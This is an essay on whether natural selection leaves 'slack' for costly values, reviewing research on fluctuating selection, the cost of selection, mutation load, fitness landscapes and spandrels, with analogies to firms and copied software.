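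In *Directional selection in temporally replicated studies is remarkably consistent*, Morrissey and Hadfield (2012) reanalysed the same data with a method that separates real variation from sampling error. They found that selection was "remarkably constant over time" in both strength and direction.

Estimation error alone could make selection appear to reverse about as often as it does in real studies. Suppose the true selection gradient is 0.1 every year and the standard error is also 0.1. The estimate then has the wrong sign in 16% of years, and selection seems to reverse from one year to the next 27% of the time. Kingsolver and Diamond counted reversals about 25% of the time in real studies, mostly where selection was weak. Cumulative selection was about 95% as large as it would have been without reversals, although in about a fifth of cases reversals cut it by more than half.

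I think Morrissey and Hadfield are right about these data. Two of the three scientists who did the 2009 survey, Siepielski and Carlson, later joined Kingsolver and colleagues in the 2012 review, which found limited evidence for frequent reversals. But Morrissey and Hadfield suspect that changes in selection over time could be important in nature and that there are good reasons why existing studies may miss them. Caruso and Morrissey (2017) found that selection varied more between the treatments in field experiments than between the years and places in observational studies. So a large enough change in conditions can alter selection even if ordinary changes from year to year usually don't.

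Opposing pressures can also cancel within a single year. Weaver, Hood and colleagues (2020), in *Trade‐off between fecundity and survival generates stabilizing selection on gall size*, studied a wasp whose larvae grow inside galls, woody swellings on the stems of live oaks. Larger galls hold more larvae, but birds attack them more often. When the researchers netted 11 trees for five years to keep the birds out, the galls became larger, averaging 19.1 millimetres long on the netted trees and 17.0 on 33 unprotected ones, though some of this difference may come from the trees themselves.

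Complete cancellation seems to be rare. Where researchers had measured two components of fitness for the same trait, Kingsolver and Diamond found that selection acted in opposite directions in 43% of cases, but the two effects balanced almost exactly in only 2%. Such a balance is also a poor source of slack, because it can end when one of the opposing pressures disappears. In the wasps, small galls had an advantage only because of the birds and lost it as soon as the birds were gone.

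A trait might also be under little pressure because the population is already close to the best value for it, where small departures barely reduce fitness. If so, average individuals should do better than extreme ones, a pattern called stabilizing selection. Kingsolver and Diamond found this pattern in body size but not in most other traits, where the opposite pattern was about as common. But field studies usually include few extreme individuals, so they could easily miss stabilizing selection.

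### Ten years of selection on water-flea DNA

Researchers choose which traits to measure in field studies partly by guessing which ones matter, but a survey of the whole genome doesn't depend on that guess. In *The genome-wide signature of short-term temporal selection*, Lynch, Wei and colleagues (2024) sequenced 72 to 92 water fleas (*Daphnia pulex*) from one pond in Indiana every spring for ten years, or about 35 generations. They tracked how common genetic variants were at about 1.4 million positions in the DNA.

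Lynch and colleagues first checked whether drift could explain the changes. That would require an effective population size of 1,000 to 7,000, but the genetic diversity in the pond implies about 600,000, so selection must have caused most of the change. Yet the rarer variant at a typical position had an average advantage of only 0.3% a year, while its yearly advantage or disadvantage typically varied by 6 to 10 percentage points, and selection in one year did little to predict selection in the next. They call this near quasi-neutrality, because the variants are under selection every year but have almost no average advantage.

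Much of the selection on a variant came from its neighbours on the chromosome. Changes that alter a protein had almost the same average selection coefficients as changes that don't. Bertram (2021), in *Allele frequency divergence reveals ubiquitous influence of positive selection in Drosophila*, likewise found that fruit fly variants of intermediate frequency typically experience selection of about 1%, even though most of them have no effect on fitness themselves. Kelly (2022), in *The genomic scale of fluctuating selection in a natural plant population*, followed yellow monkeyflowers over 23 generations and, according to Lynch and colleagues, also found substantial fluctuating selection with little consistency between years.

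These results are compatible with Morrissey and Hadfield's. A body trait that researchers chose because it seemed important can be under steady selection even if most stretches of DNA are not. The water fleas all come from a single pond. The yearly estimates also vary far more from sampling error than from real differences between positions, so only averages over many positions are reliable.

In the pond, the variance of the yearly advantage averaged 0.0065, just above twice the mean (0.006), so the swings meet Kimura's condition for losing a variant that is better on average. Fluctuations can also help preserve variety. *Genetic Footprints of Seasonal Fluctuating Selection* (2026) classes selection that changes direction as a form of balancing selection, which keeps several variants in a population. But in simulations by Lynch and colleagues, strong fluctuations at one position reduced the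 diversity of neutral variants next to it.

### Selection is not gentler in small populations

Small populations might have more slack for two reasons. Chance affects them more, as the drift barrier illustrates, and their conditions might also be easier. Wood, Yates and Fraser (2016) tested the second idea in *Are heritability and selection related to population size in nature?*, using 7,344 estimates of selection from 172 populations of 80 species. They found little evidence that the strength or direction of selection changes with population size. Traits were also no less heritable in small populations, based on a separate set of 1,735 estimates from populations of four to a million individuals.

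If so, any extra slack in small populations must come from chance. Wood and colleagues go further and suggest that drift does not overwhelm selection more in small natural populations than in large ones. That inference is weaker, because they measured heritable variation and the selection on traits but did not track how the populations evolved. They also had to use head counts, since few studies reported effective population sizes, and some small populations may have received migrants from larger ones.

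### How weak selection has to be to leave slack

Weak selection, which usually means that a typical trait has a small selection gradient, still leaves little slack over many generations. Suppose holders of a value are one standard deviation worse than non-holders on a trait with a gradient of 0.06. They then have a 6% fitness disadvantage, and if the value is perfectly heritable, their share of a large population falls from half to 1% in about 74 generations.

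Field studies could not detect many of the disadvantages that matter over such periods. When relative fitness has a standard deviation of 1, a study of 100 animals estimates a selection gradient with a standard error of about 0.1. Researchers would need around 40,000 animals to reliably distinguish a gradient of 0.01 from zero. So some of the many traits with estimates near zero may have slack, but selection may be slowly eliminating others.

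The strength of selection on fitness as a whole matters most for values that use up resources. An animal loses about 1.6% of its fitness if it spends 5% less on a trait with a proportional gradient of 0.31, but the full 5% if it gives up 5% of its offspring. A commitment to give away a tenth of everything that could have gone into growth affects fitness almost as directly as losing offspring does. A taste in music that takes no time from anything else is more like one of the many minor traits.

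Fluctuations protect a value only while its average disadvantage is small compared with the swings. With swings of 8 percentage points a year, as in the pond, the previous section's rule for firms implies that an average disadvantage of 2% outweighs the swings after about 16 years, and one of 0.1% after about 6,400 years. The slack argument therefore holds only if the value's average effect on fitness, including the effects of everything that reliably comes with it, is close to zero over the whole period in question. Neither weak selection on the average trait nor large swings from year to year shows that this is true of any particular value.

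## How costly and slow optimization is

Selection can spread a better variant only if the carriers of the old one die early or leave fewer offspring. A population can lose only so many offspring and survive, which may limit how fast it can improve. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane tried to calculate that limit in his 1957 paper "The Cost of Natural Selection".

### Haldane's cost of selection

Haldane's example is the peppered moth. Smoke in England's industrial districts killed the pale lichens on tree trunks and blackened the bark. Birds could then easily spot pale moths, and a rare dark form became common. Birds could halve the share of the more conspicuous form in a day. The species survived because only one trait was under such strong selection. If ten other unrelated traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived,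 and the species would probably have died out.

Selective deaths are the extra deaths that carriers of the old variant suffer because they lack the new one. Missing births count too. If the new variant's share is *p* and the old one has a disadvantage *s*, a fraction *s*(1 − *p*) of the population dies selectively in each generation. For organisms with one copy of each gene, adding up these fractions from the starting share *p*₀ until the new variant has taken over gives approximately

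$$D = -\ln p_0$$

Here *D* is the total number of selective deaths divided by the population size. If the new variant starts at a frequency of one in 10,000, *D* is 9.2, so a population of a million needs 9.2 million selective deaths, spread over many generations. Unless selection is very strong, *D* doesn't depend on the selection coefficient, because weaker selection causes fewer deaths per generation but takes proportionally longer.

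Organisms with two copies of each gene typically need about twice as many selective deaths, and far more if the new variant has no effect in a single copy. Haldane took 30 times the population size as the typical number of deaths. He guessed that, over long periods, selection usually lowers survival by only about 10% per generation. At that rate, a population replaces one variant about every 300 generations, and two species that differ at 1,000 genes need at least 300,000 generations to diverge. He thought this fit the slow pace of evolution in the fossil record well, but he expected his conclusions to need "drastic revision".

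About 8.5 of the 9.2 deaths per member required for the takeover occur while the new variant rises from one in 10,000 to half the population. So this limit could delay a new competitive type considerably, but it does little to slow one that is already common.

### Why the limit is probably much looser

The proteins of related species differ more than a limit of one replacement per 300 generations seems to allow. This was one of Kimura's reasons for his neutral theory, since neutral changes need no selective deaths. But *Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) points out that recent research attributes many of these changes to adaptation, which makes the limit look doubtful.

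Haldane doubted that a population could get around the limit by replacing many variants at once. Among a trillion bacteria, about one might carry three favourable variants that each have a frequency of one in 10,000. If its descendants take over, the cost is −ln(10⁻¹²), or 27.6, the same as for three separate takeovers. The biologist John Maynard Smith replied in 1968 with a model of truncation selection, in which the least fit half of the population dies in every generation. Those that die are mainly individuals with many inferior variants, so each death contributes to many replacements. Matheson and colleagues note that Maynard Smith also assumed that the survivors could always refill the population, and it is unclear how much his result depends on that.

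In 1970, the mathematical geneticist Warren Ewens found a different problem, which was that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one who has every favourable variant and probably doesn't exist. If 30 favourable variants each have a frequency of one half, only about one individual in a billion has them all. Ewens instead used the fittest individual likely to exist in a population of a million. With a 1% advantage per variant, the same 10% figure allows a replacement about every 20 generations.

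In 1971, the geneticists Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein based their calculations on offspring counts instead of an ideal individual. If each adult has *k* offspring that would survive everything except selection, the shortest sustainable interval between replacements is −ln *p*₀/ln *k* generations, where *p*₀ is the variant's starting frequency. For a variant that starts at one in 10,000, this is 97 generations if *k* is 1.1, which corresponds to the 10% guess, but only 13 if *k* is 2.

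Matheson and colleagues checked the 10% guess against data published in 2019 by Exposito-Alonso and other researchers, who had grown 517 genetic lines of thale cress under eight combinations of location, water and crowding. Between 8.5% and 95% of deaths were selective. These figures show that the selective share of deaths can exceed 10%, but they don't establish a new general limit, because plants in the wild probably suffer more random deaths than plants in an experiment, and most animals have far fewer offspring.

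Recombination, the shuffling of genes in sexual reproduction, also helps, because it can combine favourable variants in one descendant that would compete with each other if they arose in different clones. Nunney (2003), in *The cost of natural selection revisited*, simulated sexual populations adapting to a changing environment at up to seven genes at once. When ten new mutations per gene arose in each generation, a population could replace the variants at all seven genes every 40 generations. When a new mutation arose only once in ten generations, the shortest sustainable interval was about 460 generations, mainly because chance often eliminated favourable mutations while they were rare. Even then, replacing the seven one after another would have taken much longer, nearly 1,400 generations.

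The cost of selection also depends on whether the deaths would have happened anyway. If 1,000 seedlings compete for 100 places, 900 die whatever their genes, and selection affects only which ones. Nunney accepts that this kind of selection, called soft selection, doesn't endanger the population, but he expects climate and predators to cause many additional deaths. The slack debate, however, is mostly about pressure from rivals competing for limited places, which is where the cost of selection protects values least. Firms that copy a rival's methods avoid the cost entirely.

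### How much inherited design selection can maintain

Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations. The resulting loss of average fitness is the mutation load. If each offspring has *U* new harmful mutations on average, and their effects multiply, average fitness is e^(−*U*) times that of an individual with no harmful mutations. The load doesn't depend on how harmful each mutation is, because milder mutations last longer and accumulate in greater numbers.

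*Mutation load under additive fitness effects* applies this formula to humans, with an estimated *U* of 2.2. Average fitness is then 0.11, so 89% of offspring would have to die, and women would need to have about 18 children each to keep the population stable. Women don't have that many children, so the formula must leave something out.

Ewens's objection is again part of the answer. Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens (2020), in *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome*, argue that the formula may suit many microbes but not humans, because no human is free of harmful mutations. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the average person has 220 of them, and the person with the fewest among a million people has about 150. That person is about twice as fit as the average, while the hypothetical mutation-free person in the formula is nine times as fit. Truncation selection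 would reduce the load further by removing many mutations with each death.

If copying errors are frequent enough, selection can't maintain the best design. Suppose a molecule makes two copies of itself in the time its mutants take to make one, and each of its letters has a 1% chance of being miscopied. If it is 50 letters long, 61% of its copies are perfect, so it makes 1.2 perfect copies for every copy a mutant makes, and it persists. If it is 100 letters long, only 37% are perfect, so it makes 0.7 perfect copies for every copy a mutant makes, and the mutants displace it. The longest design that selection can maintain here has 68 letters.

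The chemist Manfred Eigen described this limit, the error threshold, in 1971. It creates a puzzle about the origin of life, because a long genome needs accurate copying machinery, but only a long genome can encode that machinery. *Hypercycle* calls this Eigen's paradox. Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily cause extinction. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) explains that a less fit design can take over because copying errors harm it less.

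In principle, this threshold could protect non-fitness values from a ruthless strategy that only works if its followers get hundreds of details right. But copying errors would also damage a complicated value, and the threshold hardly matters for software, because computers copy it almost perfectly.

Selection can nevertheless shape many genes at once with fairly little variation in fitness. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that population size and variation in fitness together limit how much information selection can add to a population's genomes per generation. They also found that selection needs the least variation in fitness per bit when it acts weakly on each gene.

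### How fast a population can follow a moving target

A population that adapts steadily can still fall behind if its environment changes faster. Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, simulated 120,000 populations of 1,000 individuals to see how fast a change they could keep up with. In each population, between 100 and 5,000 genes affected a single trait, and the best value of that trait moved by a fixed amount every generation. The trait's heritability and the supply of new mutations varied across populations within the ranges measured in nature.

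Only about 5% of the populations kept up for the full 240,000 generations, and half were extinct within 141. The median survivor changed by 3% of a standard deviation per generation, or one standard deviation every 33 generations. Survivors had about twice the usual supply of new variation, and adjusting for this lowers this rate to 1.9%. An older theoretical formula for the fastest sustainable change gives a median of 2.2%. Pagel and colleagues conclude that most species can sustain at most 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation. A quarter of the survivors kept up with 6.6% or more, so this is a typical range rather than a strict maximum.

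They compared this with data from 37 wild populations, nearly all of them birds, followed for a median of 29 years. In 25 of these populations, events such as migration and egg-laying had shifted to earlier in the year, at a median rate of 2.2% of a standard deviation per year. If a generation lasts two to four years, that is 4.4–8.8% per generation, so many of these birds may already be changing faster than they can sustain. The rate was lower in longer studies, and extrapolating the trend gives 2–4%, in line with the simulations. But birds can lay earlier in a warm spring without any genetic change, and Pagel and colleagues cite a review that found no direct evidence of genetic change behind these shifts. The field data are therefore a poor test of a genetic limit, and the evidence for one comes mainly from the simulations and the theory.

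Breeders have achieved much faster change. In one set of experiments, they increased the number of bristles on fruit flies by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation for 75 to 90 generations. Breeders in such experiments typically discard 80–95% of each generation and then restore the population to its original size. Few wild populations could recover from such losses every generation.

### Climbing without arriving

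More offspring, more mutations and better copying help a population adapt faster, but they may not be enough if the route to a better design is extremely long. A fitness landscape maps each possible design to its fitness, and a local peak is a design that no single change improves. Kaznatcheev (2020), in *Algorithmic Biology of Evolution and Ecology*, proves that a population can take a long time to reach a local peak, even if there is only one peak and every starting point has a short uphill route to it. Biologists usually assume instead that a population soon reaches one.

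His smallest example has six genes with two variants each. The peak is two changes away from the starting design, but a population that always adopts the fittest available single mutation takes 14 steps to reach it. Every two extra genes roughly double the number of steps. With 120 genes, the population needs about 2 × 10¹⁸ steps, which would take longer than the age of the universe even at one step per second.

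In this example, the delay depends partly on how the population searches, since somebody who could see the whole landscape would take the short route. On harder landscapes, every uphill route from some starting points is extremely long. If a standard conjecture about computation is correct, no efficient method can reliably find a peak on the hardest landscapes. Kaznatcheev therefore separates limits that come from the population, such as a lack of variation, from limits that come from the landscape. Selective deaths and copying errors belong to the first group. A larger or more fertile population can often relax such limits, but it can't make the hardest landscapes easy.

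Kaznatcheev shows that hard landscapes can exist, but leaves open how common they are. He suggests a transfer RNA gene in yeast as a candidate for one. The gene is apparently not at a fitness peak, because 2 of the 207 single mutations that researchers tested made the yeast significantly fitter. A different yeast gene does seem to be at a peak, since none of 981 mutations improved it. But the transfer RNA gene might be on an easy landscape and not have reached a peak yet, or it might be at a peak outside the laboratory.

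Another possible sign comes from a long-running experiment with *E. coli*, in which fitness has kept rising by smaller and smaller amounts. In Kaznatcheev's example, the advantage of the best next mutation shrinks roughly as 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps so far, so it is about 1% after 100 steps and 0.01% after 10,000. The bacteria's gains shrink in a similarly slow way, but so do the gains in models that assume better mutations never run out.

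A population that never reaches a fitness peak can still give up values early on if they greatly reduce its fitness. Kaznatcheev also proves that a population that always takes the fittest available step needs only a moderate number of steps to reach a point where no single change gives more than a small advantage. If giving up a value were a single change that raised fitness by 5%, the population would probably give it up long before it ran out of improvements. A hard landscape mainly protects values that reduce fitness very little, or that a population can give up only after many other changes.

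### When conditions change before selection finishes

A trait that puts its holders at a disadvantage can survive if the environment changes before selection eliminates it. Suppose a new type without the trait has a 1% advantage and starts at one in 10,000 of the population. It needs about 920 generations to reach half. If its advantage disappears after 500 generations, it has reached only 1.5%, and nearly everyone still has the trait. But if the new type had started at half the population, it would nearly have taken over by then.

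An environmental change can save a less competitive trait only if it removes the more competitive type's advantage. Thick fur is a burden in a warm climate but useful in a cold one, so an ice age can end selection against it. A commitment to give away a tenth of one's resources is a disadvantage in almost any environment, so selection against it continues after the change.

Adapting slowly is no protection by itself. In simulations by Pagel and colleagues, populations that fell too far behind their environment died out even though they had no rivals. In a less harsh environment, a poorly adapted competitor can survive as long as its rivals are about as poorly adapted. A firm with outdated methods can stay in business while the rest of its industry is outdated too, but it loses that slack once a rival modernizes.

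## Flat and rugged fitness landscapes

The shape of a fitness landscape can create slack in two ways. Where the landscape is flat, many designs are equally fit, so a competitor can move from one to another without losing fitness. Where it is rugged, a fitter design exists, but every route to it passes through less fit ones, so competitors may keep their current designs for a long time.

### The picture and its limits

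Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932 and drew it as a contour map. Selection moves a population uphill until it reaches a peak, which may be a low one. *Studies On Slack* inverts the landscape, so that lower ground means higher fitness, and compares evolution to water poured from a bucket. The water settles in the nearest puddle because it would have to flow over a small rise to reach a much deeper pit.

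A map on paper has two dimensions, but Wright acknowledged that a true one would need about 9,000, even on conservative assumptions. A valley that blocks the way on paper may have a way round it in another direction, so Ronald Fisher doubted that there were many true peaks. But Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) point out in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution* that the number of possible designs also grows with the number of genes. If fitness is random and each gene has two variants, one design in 11 is a peak when there are 10 genes and one in 21 when there are 20, but the number of peaks rises from about 93 to about 50,000. In nature, similar designs usually have similar fitness, so real landscapes should have fewer peaks than this.

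The fitness landscape can also change, because fitness often depends on which rivals are present. Coyne and colleagues describe birds that live on either small or large seeds. A bird with a medium-sized bill does badly against specialists in both, but it may have an advantage where one kind of specialist is missing, which would remove the fitness valley between the two specialists' bill sizes.

### Neutral networks in RNA

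The best-studied flat landscapes come from RNA, a chain built from four chemical letters (A, C, G and U) that folds back on itself where letters pair up. A pairs with U, and G pairs with C or, more weakly, with U. So a G–C pair can become G–U and then A–U through two single changes, and the chain stays folded throughout. Biologists use the term "neutral network" for a set of designs that have the same fitness and are connected by such single changes.

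Schuster, Fontana and colleagues (1994), in *From Sequences to Shapes and Back*, used a computer model of folding to study how sequences correspond to shapes. There are far more sequences than shapes, and most sequences fold into a few common shapes. The sequences that fold into a common shape are scattered at random among all possible sequences, and neutral networks connect them across great distances. Every common shape also lies within a few changes of any sequence.

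This makes it easier for evolution to find better designs. A population on a neutral network can drift along it without losing fitness and try out the shapes that border it. *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation* (Srivastava, Bank and colleagues, 2026) reports that if shapes have random fitness, a network that borders *n* other shapes has a 1/(*n* + 1) chance of being a peak. That is 10% for a network with 9 neighbouring shapes and 0.1% for one with 999. A plateau therefore gives its occupants slack to differ, but also more ways to find a fitter shape.

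Populations can take a very long time to reach a local fitness peak. In one simulated landscape of two-dimensional creatures, 32% of populations were still wandering after a million steps, and the rest had stopped at local peaks. Srivastava and colleagues also describe simulations in which a less fit shape took over, even though mutations could produce a fitter one, because the less fit shape arose much more often.

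### How selection creates plateaus

Selection can itself bring a population to flat ground. Hartl, Dykhuizen and Dean (1985) explained how this happens with enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells. Doubling the activity of a slow enzyme may nearly double a cell's output, but once the enzyme is fast, other steps limit the output. A simple curve with this shape is

$$w = \frac{x}{x+K}$$

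where *w* is fitness relative to its maximum, *x* is the enzyme's activity and *K* is the activity at which fitness is half its maximum. Selection keeps raising *x* up to the drift barrier, where a further small improvement brings an advantage of only about 1/(4*Ne*).

With an effective population size of 10,000, this threshold is 0.0025%. On the curve above, a 1% improvement in activity raises fitness by this amount when *x* is about 400 times *K*. Changes of 1% in either direction are then nearly neutral, but halving the enzyme's activity lowers fitness by about 0.25%, which is 100 times the threshold. In a population of a million, selection would push activity 100 times higher. Halving it would then lower fitness by only 0.0025%, which is still 100 times the lower threshold for that population. On a plateau of this kind, selection therefore has little effect on small changes in activity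 but still acts against large losses.

Lunzer, Golding and Dean (2010), in *Pervasive Cryptic Epistasis in Molecular Evolution*, studied an *E. coli* enzyme that helps make leucine, a building block of proteins. According to the curve they fitted, a bacterium that loses half of the enzyme's activity grows about 0.03% less well, and one that loses 90% grows about 0.3% less well. They introduced 168 single mutations and predicted that 65% of them would change fitness by less than 0.001% per generation. *E. coli* populations are so large that selection could still act on many of these small differences. Lunzer and colleagues think many of the mutations are neutral anyway, because bacteria in nature can usually get leucine from their surroundings.

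Plateaus become flatter when many parts contribute to the result. According to *Formalizing the law of diminishing returns in metabolic networks*, the enzymes in a network share control over its output, and their shares add up to one. With 100 enzymes, a 1% improvement in one raises output by 0.01% on average.

A population can get stuck on such a plateau far below the best possible design. Heckmann, Zielinski and Palsson (2018), in *Modeling genome-wide enzyme evolution predicts strong epistasis underlying catalytic turnover rates*, simulated the evolution of *E. coli* from ancestors with very slow enzymes. Growth levelled off at about 0.5 per hour, although it could have reached 1.58 if every enzyme with room to improve had been as fast as the fastest known ones. Each further improvement freed up so little protein that it was effectively neutral. The population's slack would have ended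 if a rival had made all the improvements at once and grown three times as fast.

Hartl and colleagues list several exceptions, including enzymes that work best at one precise level of activity and enzymes with more than one function. A change in the environment can also create fitness differences where the landscape used to be flat.

### Survival of the flattest

When copying is unreliable, a slow competitor on a flat part of the fitness landscape can beat a fast one on a steep peak. *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003) gives an example with two strains whose mutations are all either harmless or lethal. One mutation in ten is harmless in strain A, and one in five is harmless in strain B. If every offspring has a mutation, B's offspring are twice as likely to survive, so B wins even if A reproduces 1.5 times as fast. If only half of the offspring have a mutation, 55%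 of A's offspring survive compared with 60% of B's, and A wins because it reproduces faster. The outcome switches when about 91% of offspring have a mutation.

Claus Wilke and colleagues tested the idea in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), using computer programs that copied themselves with errors and competed for limited resources. The researchers let 40 pairs of populations evolve, each pair from a common ancestor, with a mutation rate four times as high in one population as in the other. In 12 pairs, the organisms from the low-mutation population evolved to copy themselves more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts, and in two of these more than ten times as fast. The researchers then had the organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete directly. In all 12, the faster organisms won at low mutation rates and the slower ones won at high mutation rates.

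The slower organisms survived because they left more working descendants at high mutation rates. Selection favored them, rather than being too weak to remove them. Similarly, a restaurant chain with a simple menu that any cook can learn may outgrow a better restaurant whose chef can't train a successor.

This effect is unlikely to protect many values. In one of the 12 pairs, the slower organisms began to win only at about 1.25 mutations per copy, far above the error rate of ordinary software. When Wilke and Adami reviewed the evidence from living things, it was weak. RNA viruses mutate about once per copy, but virologists had not clearly shown that a slower strain could displace a faster one through this effect.

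### How a lineage crosses a fitness valley

In *Studies On Slack*, Alexander explains ruggedness with an imaginary planet of eyeless animals. An eye there has three parts, which have to evolve in order. Each part requires an animal to eat 1% more, and none is useful until all three are present, but a complete eye is a huge advantage. If the less fit animal always died, no lineage would keep the first part long enough to acquire the second. Real eyes probably evolved through stages that were each useful, as Alexander notes, so the planet is a deliberately hard case.

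To see what a spell of easier competition changes, suppose there are a billion animals, each part of an eye arises once in a million births, and each part lowers fitness by 1%. In every generation, 1,000 animals are born with a new first part. Their lineages shrink by 1% per generation, so about 100,000 animals have one part at any time. On average, these produce one animal with two parts every ten generations, which keeps about five such animals alive. At that rate, a third part completes an eye once in 200,000 generations.

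Now suppose food is so plentiful for 500 generations that having to eat more is no disadvantage. By the end, about 600,000 animals have one part of the eye and about 180 have two. The chance that a complete eye appears during this period is 3.6%, compared with 0.25% in 500 ordinary generations. Alexander stresses that competition then has to return, because otherwise the eye will spread no faster than a useless trait.

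With the same numbers, strong competition slows the crossing but doesn't prevent it. In a large population, the first part doesn't have to become common, because a few disadvantaged carriers are enough to produce the next mutation. Biologists call this stochastic tunnelling. A small population relies on drift instead. Among 20 animals, a new first part has a 4.1% chance of taking over despite its disadvantage, but it arises only once in 50,000 generations, so the first step alone takes more than a million generations. Srivastava and colleagues cite simulations in which populations of intermediate size often reached the highest peaks on average, which supports Alexander's view that evolution works best with some competition and some slack.

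Wider valleys take much longer to cross. In the example, adding a fourth part that reduced fitness as much and was just as rare would make the wait 30,000 times longer. Esser and Kraut (2025), in *Crossing a fitness valley in a changing environment*, prove that a temporary advantage can shorten such waits considerably. In their model, one intermediate type does badly on average but well in one phase of a repeating cycle, such as a season. It multiplies during each good phase, and the crossing is most likely when it is most numerous.

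A valley therefore protects competitors from a fitter design that nobody has reached, while slack helps somebody cross the valley and reach it. Alexander's business example is Japan's car industry, which developed behind tariffs until its methods were better than those of the American firms. An eyeless animal that cares about something other than winning benefits from years of plenty, but those years also make it more likely that its descendants will have to compete with animals that can see.

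### Wright's shifting balance

Wright thought that evolution depended on such crossings. "To evolve, the species must not be under strict control of natural selection," he wrote in 1932. In his shifting balance theory, a species consists of many small groups that exchange a few migrants. Drift takes one group into a valley, and selection then takes it up a higher peak on the other side. This group, now fitter, sends out more migrants than the others, and its design spreads through the whole species.

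Coyne and colleagues accept that the first two steps can happen, but only in very small groups or across very shallow valleys. Their simplest case is a gene with two variants. Individuals with two copies of either variant are equally fit, and those with one of each have a disadvantage *s*. The chance that drift takes a group of *N* individuals to the bottom of this valley is proportional to e^(−*Ns*). At a disadvantage of 10%, this chance is about 8,000 times smaller for a group of 100 than for a group of 10.

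Coyne and colleagues consider the third step of Wright's theory even less likely. When migrants from the fitter group mate with their neighbours, their offspring can inherit an unfit mixture of the two designs, which stops the better one from spreading. They also found no good evidence that breeders achieve more by selecting within many small groups than within one large population, and they knew of no adaptation that only Wright's theory could explain.

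Their case against shifting balance as a general explanation of adaptation is convincing. But the objection to the third step depends on sexual reproduction, so it applies less to competitors that copy each other's designs whole. Software users, for example, install a complete program, not a mix of the old version and the new one. Firms are in between, because a manager who adopts half of a rival's production system may end up with something worse than either the rival's system or the firm's old one.

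### Rugged landscapes can still be easy to climb

Biologists can now measure landscapes directly by building thousands of variants of a gene or a stretch of DNA. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* covers 17,765 variants of a site where a protein attaches to DNA and switches off a gene. Of these, 2,092 are peaks, and only 58 of the peaks work better than the natural site. *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* reports 2,154 to 2,453 peaks for each of three other proteins. Some of these peaks may not be real, because a variant can look like a peak when its fitter neighbours are missing from the data.

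High peaks can be within reach even when a landscape has many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues report that even on completely random landscapes with four variants per position, a peak can be reached by uphill routes from about 53% of all designs on average. In a study of an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to an antibiotic, five mutations separated a weak version from a strong one. The mutations could occur in 120 orders, and resistance rose at every step in 18 of them. A population needs only one such route, but it may take a different uphill route and end on a low peak, so it isn't guaranteed to find the best design.

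So valleys probably protect competitors less than a drawing with a few isolated peaks suggests. They protect a value only if every available way of giving it up lowers fitness at first. For example, a workshop may treat its staff generously because it depends on their skill. If it cuts wages, its best people leave, and it can't afford machines to replace them. A loan for the machines would remove this protection, because the workshop could then stop being generous without first becoming less competitive.

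### Which values lie on a plateau

Two values lie on the same plateau if their holders behave identically in every way that affects fitness. Suppose two owners reinvest all their profits for 50 years, one to found a museum and the other to die rich. Until the museum opens, selection can't favor one owner's firm over the other's, just as it can't favor one of two RNA sequences that fold into the same shape and work equally well.

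Whether a difference is neutral can depend on the rest of the design. Lunzer and colleagues introduced 168 mutations into the *E. coli* enzyme one at a time, covering every difference between it and another bacterium's version. The enzyme works in both species, but 63 of the mutations impaired the *E. coli* version, and one cut its performance by 96%. Likewise, a goal that makes no difference in a family firm might cause trouble in a company whose shareholders can replace the manager.

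A value that uses resources usually lies on a slope in the fitness landscape. *Evolutionary pressures on microbial metabolic strategies in the chemostat* (Wortel, Bosdriesz and colleagues, 2016) shows this for enzymes when the resources needed to make them are taken into account. A cell that makes more of an enzyme than it needs has less material for everything else, so there is a best amount, and selection acts against cells that make more or less. Selection also acts against a firm's donations if the firm's growth is proportional to its investment.

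Diminishing returns can flatten this slope too. Suppose a firm's success depends on its resources as fitness depends on enzyme activity in the curve above, and the firm has 400 times the amount *K*. If it gives away a tenth of its resources, its fitness falls by only about 0.03%. That is far below the 1.7% threshold for a field of 30 equal competitors, though selection would act on it in a population of a million.

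But the curve flattens only if there are no useful ways left to use extra resources. The owner of a single restaurant soon runs out of ways to improve it, whereas an owner who opens branches can keep using money to grow. Bostrom's uploads would be like the second owner, because an upload with spare money could rent another computer and copy itself again.

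## Why traits persist that were never selected for

Even a value that puts its holders at a disadvantage can survive if it is linked to a useful trait, or if it used to be useful and selection hasn't removed it yet. Biologists have argued for decades about how many traits persist in these ways, and the same question applies to human values. If art, curiosity and kindness help people compete, their existence isn't evidence of slack, though people often take it to be.

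### The spandrels of San Marco

In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin criticized biologists for dividing organisms into separate traits and assuming that natural selection had shaped each one for a purpose. They called this approach the adaptationist programme.

The title of "The Spandrels of San Marco" refers to St Mark's Basilica in Venice, whose central dome rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet, they leave a tapering triangular surface, which Gould and Lewontin call a spandrel. A dome on arches has to have some surface there, and the artists used it for mosaics. The mosaics fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the surfaces for them.

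Gould and Lewontin also complained that biologists accepted adaptive explanations because they were plausible, without testing the alternatives. One researcher placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were less aggressive towards the dummy and their mates each time. He concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. He could have tested this by showing other males a dummy for the first time after egg-laying, but he didn't. When another team tried a similar experiment on a related species, the males never threatened their mates after inspecting the dummy, and the team explained this as an adaptation too.

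Gould and Lewontin listed five alternatives to the assumption that selection shaped a trait for its present use:

- Chance: drift can spread a variant that has no advantage, or even a slightly harmful one.
- Correlation: a part changes because selection acts on another part linked to it.
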